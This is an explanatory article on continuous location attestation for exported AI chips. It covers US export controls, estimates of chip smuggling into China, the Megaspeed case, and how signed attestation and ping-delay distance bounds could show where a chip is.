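# Continuous Location Attestation for AI Chips and the Debate over Scope Creep

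## AI chips, export controls and smuggling

Location attestation lets an AI chip give evidence, backed by a cryptographic key, of its approximate location. It is continuous when the check repeats automatically at short intervals for as long as the chip is in use. The United States is considering requiring location checks on exported AI chips, mainly to catch smuggling into China. The idea has started an argument about scope creep, the growth of a system beyond its original purpose. Supporters think the law can limit the checks to one purpose, while critics expect governments to find other uses for them once the system exists.

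### The chips and the controls

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor built to train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many calculations in parallel. This makes it good at drawing video-game images and, as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* explains, at machine learning. Developers need these chips in bulk. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 in 2023 at about 25,000. CSIS argues that the export controls are aimed at AI and restrict chips as a means to that end.

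A few US companies design most of the leading AI chips. Nvidia is far ahead of the others, which include AMD, Google and Amazon. It had been making GPUs for years before AI developers wanted them, and it can have its designs built at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer with the most advanced factories. Chinese companies, especially Huawei, also design AI chips but struggle to make enough of them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million Nvidia GPUs that year.

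The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over shipments from the United States and re-exports from one foreign country to another. In October 2022, Commerce put controls on all chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia responded with slower models for the Chinese market, the H800 and later the H20. A year after the first rule, BIS tightened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), citing China's military modernization.

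Policy on direct sales to China has gone back and forth since. Commerce required licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In August the White House announced a deal that would let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China if they gave the US government 15% of the sales, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Until January 2026, BIS by default denied applications to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review, with conditions that include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China are still barred.

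The rules on third countries matter at least as much for smuggling. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. A Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could therefore generally buy restricted chips without a US license. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a license since November 19, 2026, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

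Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, welcomed the rule in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* but expects smugglers to shift to countries it doesn't cover, such as Nepal or Bhutan. The rule also limits how much computing power foreign data centers may rent to Chinese companies. Renting is a separate problem from smuggling, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that is at its documented location.

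### From designer to data center

Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. The way the chip trade works creates opportunities for diversion, for example when a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is shipped to a cloud company in Southeast Asia.

TSMC makes and packages AI chips in Taiwan, and they may then cross one or two borders for testing before being installed in servers. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigated the trade, found that older Nvidia chips were shipped from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants provide a plausible reason for the shipments, and then to Hong Kong. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of them in one day in March 2025, shortly before the controls tightened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

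Next, a server maker builds the B300 into a machine with other chips. The server may go through a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that each sale is an opening for smugglers. He added that US law enforcement has a much harder time noticing a diversion or intervening because manufacturing happens abroad.

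Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling method to Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Other schemes rely on false paperwork from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of declaring Japan as the destination for B300 servers bound for China, and that 74 of the 130 servers in the case reached China.

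High prices in China motivate chip smuggling. Sellers there have offered B300 servers for up to $3 million each, compared with about $550,000 in the United States, according to a New York Post investigation relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми* (2026). Selling a smuggled chip is not a crime in China, so sellers there can advertise.

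Servers delivered to a real data center can still be diverted. They can sit in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and an owner can resell them later. BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and visits to overseas buyers. These sources do catch smugglers, but most of them cover a sale or a shipment, and a visit shows only where a server was that day. After that, BIS has little information unless somebody reports a problem, and it has few staff and little money to investigate.

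### How many chips

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorized countries indisputable, but says the exact volume is unknown. The figure now being cited, including by Tavenner, is that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is very close to the central estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90% interval of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

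Epoch AI, a research institute, reached its estimate by measuring the flow of smuggled chips at both the exporting and receiving ends. At the export end, it listed the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, discounted them for claims that might be false or shipments that might never have arrived, and then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a central estimate of 25%, based partly on what is known about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends most on this assumption, since the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

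The model's China-side estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. It uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and, for most of the period, about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bring chips in without going through the gray market. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the export-side one, giving more weight to the export side.

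It also measured the smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power, because one Blackwell chip can match several older GPUs. The median estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about a third of China's.

The method for the Chinese end came largely from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Epoch AI gives the estimate's central value as about 140,000. Grunewald and his co-author Tim Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000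 H100s. CNAS (2025) itself describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

The newsletter ChinaTalk later published an estimate that is also close to Epoch AI's, but it started from the CNAS figure. The three estimates share methods and rely on many of the same news stories, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and matches the direction and route expected of smuggling.

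Some estimates are much higher. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has ended up in China, perhaps 1.5 million GPUs, though it has not published a count. Nvidia gives a much lower figure. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, "a drop in the bucket". That figure excludes any diversion that has not reached the courts, which is the part in dispute. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since a quantity that is small relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales can be large relative to China's supply.

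Prosecutors have established far less smuggling than any of the models estimate. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, as of April 2026, adds up to about 157,000 chips, but about 130,000 of those come from just two cases, and the allegations are mostly unproven. The larger case is the indictment of people linked to the server maker Super Micro, which involves $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The best-supported entry is the case against Hao Global, where a plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 chips. That figure should not be taken as the true scale of smuggling, and the figure of 450,000 is an estimate rather than a count. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips, though the total could be off by a factor of two or more either way.

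### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The other large case on the list is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion including related hardware. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. People outside the company know little about the difference, and Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips were diverted.

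The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. In a November 2025 interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (2026) recounts that senators questioned him about that remark a year later. By then, Huang had resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board had reinstated him on November 23.

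Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he now believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He spoke of "sources of leakages" in a vast supply chain and placed the leak with "our customers' customers' customer" (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026). He said Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments and suspected that Megaspeed did not want it to see every box, but had found no proof of smuggling (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in China, including at a data center project in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

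Whoever turns out to be right, the case weakens the argument that paperwork and inspections are enough. Nvidia had sales records, commercial leverage over the customer and people on site counting servers, yet it could not account for tens of thousands of chips. Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also pointed to a step Nvidia had taken days earlier. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes this step as requiring customers to use software that tracks chips. The software is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks for exported advanced chips.

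Whether continuous location attestation for AI chips is wise depends partly on whether it can reliably show a chip's location, even when the chip's holder wants to hide it. It also depends on whether a system built to find smuggled chips would stay limited to that purpose.

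## What location attestation proves, and what makes it continuous

A successful location check supports only the claim that the chip holding a particular secret key was inside a particular region at a particular time. Export rules also depend on who owns the chip, who uses it and what they use it for, which a location check does not establish.

### Identity, location and freshness

A chip identifies itself by signing its reply with its key. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip, provided nobody has copied the key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a substitute for GPU renters who have no access to signed attestation. The substitute recognizes a GPU by a physical fingerprint taken earlier, which is a weaker guarantee than a key.

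The evidence for location is a measurement, usually of how long the chip's reply takes to reach servers at known places. Separate evidence is needed to show that the reply is new, because otherwise a smuggler could record valid replies in Kuala Lumpur and play them back later from Shenzhen.

A single exchange has to supply all of this evidence, so the reply that the server times must also carry the signature. If the server timed an ordinary network reply and asked for the signature separately, the smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the timing request quickly while the GPU in China supplied the signature more slowly.

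The attested region can be large. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes showing that a chip is in an approved place from showing only that it is not in a forbidden one. The weaker claim is easier to establish and harder to fake, and it is enough to detect chips in China. It would not reveal that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, which can also count as diversion.

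### Remote attestation step by step

IAPS treats location verification as a kind of remote attestation, an existing computer security technique. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party decides how to act on the result. For an exported GPU, the verifier might be a service that Nvidia runs, and the relying party might be BIS.

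Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how the process runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. With the random challenge included, it goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
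2. When the GPU starts up, it derives a second key pair for signing reports. The burned-in key signs a certificate for this second pair, so that a verifier can trace it back to the chip.
3. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the GPU as a challenge.
4. The GPU returns a signed report tied to that nonce. The report contains 64 records of measurements, including digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings.
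5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the report-signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, since the machine's operator could have tampered with the one on the machine. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia supplies.

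The nonce shows that the signature is fresh. The GPU could not have signed the nonce before the verifier created it, so the signature must date from between the challenge and the reply. NVIDIA's technical documentation page *GPU Claims* lists the nonce and an overall pass or fail among the items in the final result.

These steps don't show where the GPU is. Nvidia built them so that cloud customers could confirm they were sending sensitive data to a genuine, correctly configured GPU. A location system uses the same signed reply and adds the timing. It also has to work even if the chip's owner, who may be the smuggler, tries to defeat it. Nvidia publishes little about the design, so outsiders have trouble judging how well it suits that use. Gu and colleagues had to work it out from patents, presentations, experiments and the one open-source component, and their sources conflicted on which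 processor on the GPU produces the report.

A failed attestation doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. According to an Nvidia advisory, some Hopper GPUs fail after Nvidia's diagnostics permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers don't recognize the change. These GPUs still have the right key and may be where they should be. A location system could avoid these false alarms by reporting identity and location separately from firmware state.

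Support for attestation depends on the chip's generation and the software. Nvidia introduced the process above with Hopper and planned it for Blackwell as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from the machine's operator. Fleet Intelligence uses related technology outside that mode. According to Nvidia's launch post, the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, can therefore sign an attestation report in confidential computing mode, but Fleet Intelligence has no cryptographic proof of which H100 it is monitoring. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, is not on the service's list.

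### How other controls differ

Location attestation produces information and leaves the chip running. The table compares it with other controls that come up in the same debate.

| Control | What officials can learn | What it can do to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Location attestation | Which chip replied and a region it was in at the time | Nothing |
| Shipment tracker | Where a package went | Nothing |
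| Self-reported inventory | Which chips the holder says it has | Nothing |
| Geofencing | Nothing, unless the chip also reports its location | Restrict or stop it outside an approved area |
| Kill switch | Nothing | Disable it on a remote command |
| License to run | That the holder has asked for a renewal | Slow or stop it when the license runs out |
| Workload attestation | How much computing the chip did, or what kind | Nothing |

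Location attestation does not work during shipping, because a GPU in a crate has no power and cannot answer a challenge. The carrier can still track the package. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that auditors compare tracking data with export licenses and warehouse records. Tracking data would not reveal that someone had removed the servers and sent the crate on without them.

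Inventories depend on the holder's honesty or on an inspector's visit. BIS already requires logs and semi-annual reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centers with advance approval to receive controlled chips. Inspectors can compare the logs with the serial numbers on the machines. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants replaced servers they had already shipped to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Those replicas might pass a visual check, but they could not sign a challenge with the missing GPUs' keys.

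Geofencing restricts a chip's operation based on its location. IAPS calls this region locking and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chip can work out its own position and restrict itself without reporting to anyone. If the chip relies on GPS, a false signal could keep it running in China, and regulators would have no way of knowing.

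Kill switches and licenses to run don't need location data. A kill switch works only if the command reaches the chip, so a smuggler might defeat it by disconnecting the machine. Disconnecting doesn't defeat a license to run, because the chip is restricted unless the owner gets a new license. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a digital license authorizes a certain amount of computation, a meter on the chip counts it, and the chip slows or shuts down when the allowance is gone. Intel already sells some chip features in a similar way.

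Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence has neither function. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that if Nvidia found one of its GPUs in China through the software, it could not switch the GPU off. Some proposals would combine location checks with the power to disable chips, and they are a large part of the argument about scope creep.

Workload attestation covers the computation itself. O'Gara and colleagues discuss signed records of how much computing a chip has done, ways of telling AI training from other work, and checks on a model's training data. A location ping discloses none of this, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) stresses. But the software that sends the ping may collect more than location. Fleet Intelligence also tracks each GPU's power draw, temperature and utilization, which give some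 indication of how heavily its owner is using it.

### Chips that are off, isolated, rented or resold

A chip that is switched off cannot reply to the verifier. Its last signed reply shows where it was then, but it may have been moved since. This gap does no immediate harm while the chip is off, because it can't be used to train models. But a smuggler can turn the chip on in China and never let it contact the verifier, which then can't distinguish it from a chip in storage.

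Isolated networks cause a similar problem for honest owners. Some data centers keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with this practice as an open question. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* documentation describes an offline mode that writes data to local files. An owner could carry a signed report out of the building in such a file. If the report included a recent nonce, it would establish the chip's identity and a rough date. It would not reliably establish location, because the time someone takes to carry a file does not indicate how far away the chip is. Measuring distance by timing would require a trusted server inside the isolated network, and an inspector would then have to confirm where that server was.

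Chips that a barred company rents remotely pass every location check, since nobody has moved them. Avellar and Grunewald put this problem under end-user and end-use verification, which call for different tools, such as background checks on customers and audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each one. Commerce's November 2026 rules require a license to send advanced chips to a data center that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Location attestation can help a little, since investigators can use it to find out which operator to ask for customer records.

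A sale within one building is even harder to detect. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company sells 500 GPUs to a barred buyer who leaves them in the same racks. The keys and the location stay the same, so the checks still pass. Export controls can still apply, because they cover transfers within a country as well as shipments across borders. IAPS discusses a central registry linking each chip to its purchaser and place of deployment, but this would help only if someone reported the sale or an auditor noticed it. The new owner might have to re-enroll the chips in the monitoring software, which would leave a trace, but a cooperative seller could avoid this by keeping the old account open.

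### Interval, grace period and silence

People use the word "continuous" for different schedules. CNAS describes chips that answer pings "periodically" but doesn't say how often. Fleet Intelligence streams data about GPUs in near real time but runs its integrity checks daily or on demand. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) describes the new requirement for foreign cloud companies as a permanent obligation, although Nvidia's announcement mentions verifying identity and location during BIS audits. A system could collect data all day while officials see a location result only once a year.

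A more exact definition would specify the interval between checks, the grace period before a missing reply counts as a problem, and what happens then. The interval and the grace period together limit how long a missing chip can go unnoticed. With daily checks and a three-day grace period, the limit is about four days. Checking every minute would shorten this by less than a day, while extending the grace period to 30 days would make detection little faster than with monthly inspections. Smugglers need time to move servers and install them elsewhere, so daily checks are probably frequent enough, and the length of the grace period deserves more attention.

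Setting it to zero would be impractical because operators turn machines off for maintenance and networks fail. The verifier can fail too. Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia's to check GPUs, and Intel warns that a long delay in Nvidia's service can cause the nonce to expire. If 1% of compliant chips failed to report each day, a fleet of 100,000 would generate 1,000 false alarms a day. The 1% is only an illustration, but Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that in systems where operators would scrap machines that fail attestation, one bad signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions of dollars.

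Detecting a missing report also requires a list of the chips that should be reporting. This matters most for chips that have never reported. A deadline for the first report would have to give honest buyers time to unpack their servers, or require owners to explain the delay. A smuggler who diverts a shipment on its way to the data center would get the same extra time, so even a system that checks every day could take months to flag those chips.

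When a chip does not reply, the response can range from a log entry to an inspection or a shutdown. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation has no effect on security if nobody looks at the results. Avellar and Grunewald would use delay-based checks as a "continuous first line of detection" and follow up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. O'Gara and colleagues consider a stricter rule for replies that arrive too slowly, under which regulators could assume that a chip is in a restricted location if the measurement cannot rule it out.

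A machine can also apply the penalty itself. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a protected timer that forces a computer to reboot when fresh attestation results stop arriving, as a defense against malware that blocks updates. If a similar timer stopped an AI chip from working, the chip would in effect need a license to run. The same location checks can therefore either just provide information or control whether the chip runs, depending on what happens when results stop arriving.

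### Checking a random sample

Regulators can catch a large diversion without checking every chip. Suppose they check a random 5% each month and a diverted chip always fails the check. Each diverted chip then has a 95% chance of escaping that month. For a batch of 200, the chance that all of them escape is 0.95^200, or roughly one in 28,500.

Small diversions can go undetected for much longer. A single chip waits 20 months on average before being selected, and has a 54% chance of going undetected for the first year. A batch of ten has a 60% chance of going undetected for the first month. A batch must contain at least 59 chips for the chance of catching one or more in the first month to exceed 95%.

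Software can challenge a whole fleet every day with little effort, so sampling is more useful for checks that take more work. Avellar and Grunewald propose one such check, in which an end user must return selected chips at short notice. The selection has to be unpredictable, or the user could prepare the right chips in advance.

The calculation also assumes that investigators can tell a diverted chip from one with an ordinary fault. In a fleet of 100,000, a 5% sample contains 5,000 chips, and if 1% of chips that haven't been diverted fail to respond, the sample will include about 50 ordinary faults. A diverted batch of 200 adds about ten more failures. Ten failures at one customer would stand out, but if the smugglers had taken one chip from each of 200 customers, each of those ten would look like an ordinary fault.

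## How signal delay shows where a chip can be

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, sets an upper bound on a chip's distance from a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known location that sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The method doesn't rely on the chip holder's claims about its location.

### The distance bound

The round-trip time starts when the landmark sends its challenge and ends when the reply arrives. In between, the challenge travels to the chip, the chip prepares an answer, and the answer travels back. If the chip is at distance *d* and signals move at speed *v*, the two journeys alone take at least 2*d*/*v*. The measured time *t* can't be shorter than that, so:

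*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Processing inside the chip, queues in routers and winding cables all make *t* longer, which loosens the bound but can't make it wrong.

The bound also depends on the signal speed assumed. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the bound at vacuum speed, or 100 km at fiber speed. Fiber speed gives a good working estimate because most long-distance internet traffic travels through fiber. But a determined smuggler might set up a radio or laser link, whose signals travel through air or space at nearly the vacuum speed, so a strict bound has to use vacuum speed.

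The strict bound is harder for honest owners to meet. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expects the bound would often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. IAPS's worked examples use fiber speed instead. They also start from one-way times, which a landmark can't measure directly without relying on the chip's clock. A landmark can time the round trip and halve it using only its own clock.

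A fast reply is much more informative than a slow one, because a chip's holder can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply may come from a distant chip, a nearby chip on a bad network, or a nearby chip whose holder is stalling. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Light in a vacuum could travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about 133 ms, so a reply that takes longer than that could have come from anywhere on Earth.

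### A chip in Malaysia

Suppose an exporter has a license to ship a chip to Malaysia, and the chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 6 ms. The strict bound puts the chip within 300 × 6 / 2, or 900 km, of the landmark. The southern coast of Hainan, a Chinese island, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 ms at vacuum speed and about 20 ms through straight fiber. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or in mainland China, which is farther away.

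The chip could still be outside Malaysia, because the 900 km circle also contains Singapore, most of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could narrow the area. If the chip replied to that landmark in 1 ms, it would be within 150 km of the city, which would rule out Singapore and Thailand.

### Close to a border

Ruling out China is much harder in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there can strictly exclude China only if the reply arrives within about 0.9 ms. A chip in the same city on a well-connected network could reply that quickly. But if the chip is in a data center 60 km from Hanoi and the cable route is twice that long, the reply takes at least 1.2 ms, which gives a bound of 120 km at fiber speed and 180 km at vacuum speed. The working estimate of 120 km would rule out China, but the strict bound of 180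 km would not.

The same arithmetic shows where to place landmarks. Over perfectly straight fiber, a chip *r* km away replies in *r*/100 ms, which gives a strict bound of 1.5*r* km. To rule out a forbidden country, the landmark must therefore be more than 1.5 times as far from that country as from the chip, or more than three times as far if detours double the travel time. The best position is close to the data center and, where possible, on the side away from the border.

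Japan is easier, but the choice of speed still matters. IAPS takes measured ping times from the company WonderNetwork and imagines a Japanese buyer whose closest landmark is in Osaka:

| Where the chip really is | One-way time to Osaka | Bound at fiber speed | IAPS's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | China is implausible |
| Shanghai, after an illegal resale | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | China is possible, so investigate |

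At vacuum speed, however, the bound for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the strict version could not rule out Shanghai and would not clear the honest owner. Tokyo was deliberately left without a landmark in this example. If it had one, a reply in 2 ms would put the chip within 300 km of the city, which would clear the owner at either speed.

### The check in order

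Published designs differ in detail. A technical note from IAPS and the account by O'Gara and colleagues suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The seller or manufacturer enrolls the chip by entering its public key and approved location in a register. The owner then sets the data center's firewall to let the chip communicate with the landmarks, because firewalls normally block outside pings.
2. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to others near its claimed location. Each landmark sends a new random challenge and starts its clock.
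3. The chip signs the challenge with its protected key. Most GPUs can't run the network exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor, its CPU, relays the messages.
4. The landmark stops its clock when the signed reply arrives. It repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since network trouble can only add delay.
5. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance. The system draws a circle for each landmark and finds the region where all the circles overlap.
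6. The system compares that region with the approved location and with the countries where the chip may not go, and reaches a verdict.
7. The landmarks sign their measurements, and the system stores them with the verdict so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

The CPU in the third step must only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If it held a copy of the GPU's key, it could answer in place of a GPU that was somewhere else. Newer products that combine a CPU and GPU make the two harder to separate.

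The fifth step narrows the chip's location to an area. A delay gives only a maximum distance, so the chip must be somewhere inside a circle around each landmark, where all the circles overlap. Adding a landmark can shrink that area but can't enlarge it. People often call this step triangulation, but that suggests exact distances, three of which would fix a point on a map. Other methods use past measurements to calculate the most probable location. They can be more precise, but an owner can shift their result by deliberately delaying some replies, while the circles will still contain the chip.

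A landmark in Singapore can show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. If a smuggled chip replied normally from Shenzhen, the landmark couldn't confirm that the chip was outside China. Proving that it was in Shenzhen would require a fast reply to a landmark in or near the city, and IAPS warns that the Chinese military could get physical access to landmarks inside China and tamper with them. In most cases, the system would therefore give investigators a reason to look for a chip but not its exact location. The technical note from IAPS proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings have persisted for hours or days.

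The certificate in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* shows one workable format for recording a location check. It includes a digital fingerprint of the location evidence, so any later change would be obvious. It also identifies the public measurement used, which anyone can download to recalculate the region. Keeping the raw times makes a mistaken verdict easier to challenge, and lets someone with better maps of the network later work out a more precise location than the original check needed.

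### Detours and processing time

Internet traffic takes routes that depend on cables, congestion and commercial agreements between network companies. IAPS describes a packet that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart, by way of St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The measurements in the Japanese example include similar delays. The recorded time between Tokyo and Osaka, about 400 km apart, was about 2.3 times what straight fiber would need, and for Shanghai it was about 3.6 times. In countries with less developed networks, a provider may send traffic between two local machines through another country, which makes a nearby chip look distant.

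Landmarks can correct for some of this by measuring the delays between them. Their positions are known, so each pair supplies a distance and a measured delay. The technical note from IAPS proposes fitting a curve to these pairs so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it, then using the curve to convert a chip's delay into a maximum distance. Network conditions change, so the landmarks would have to keep updating the curve.

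Calibration produces much smaller circles, but they are no longer physical limits. About 5% of the measured pairs are farther apart than the curve allows, and a chip with an unusually direct connection could also be farther away than the curve allows. A smuggler might deliberately lease such a connection. A cautious system could use the calibrated distance to choose which chips to investigate and use only the strict bound to rule out locations.

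The chip also needs time to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the strict bound, so 5 ms adds 750 km even if the chip is next to the landmark. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time the chip could need to sign. If signing usually takes 5 ms but sometimes takes 3 ms, subtracting 5 ms could make the circle 300 km too small and exclude the chip's real location.

Cryptographers have also found ways to keep the slow work out of the timed exchange. The chip first commits to secret random bits, fixing them without revealing them. When the clock starts, the landmark sends its own random bits, and the chip combines the two sets with a very quick operation. The chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards, when time no longer matters. This works only if the secret bits stay inside the chip's protected hardware. Otherwise the owner could give them to a computer closer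 to the landmark.

### Why nearby landmarks matter

The three location tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* show how much precision depends on having a landmark nearby. They covered rented GPU machines and mostly used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices:

- For a machine with an Nvidia B200, the nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms. That is a radius of 79 km at fiber speed, or about 119 km at vacuum speed. Combining 168 devices placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations.
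- For a machine with an older V100, the nearest reliable device gave a radius of 298 km, and the combined measurements placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site.
- For a machine in Sofia, the test used a sparser set of 30 landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the measurements couldn't distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

The B200 test began with 169 devices, but one gave an impossibly short reply time because its registered location was wrong. The other measurements made the error obvious. With only a few landmarks, such an error could have excluded the machine's true location. These tests also timed ordinary network replies rather than replies signed by the GPU, so they show what precision the network allows. A secure check would have to add the signing time.

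Other research has reached similar precision with good landmark coverage. According to the IAPS technical note, one project located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another was about as precise in the United States using 450. IAPS reports that recent methods have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed.

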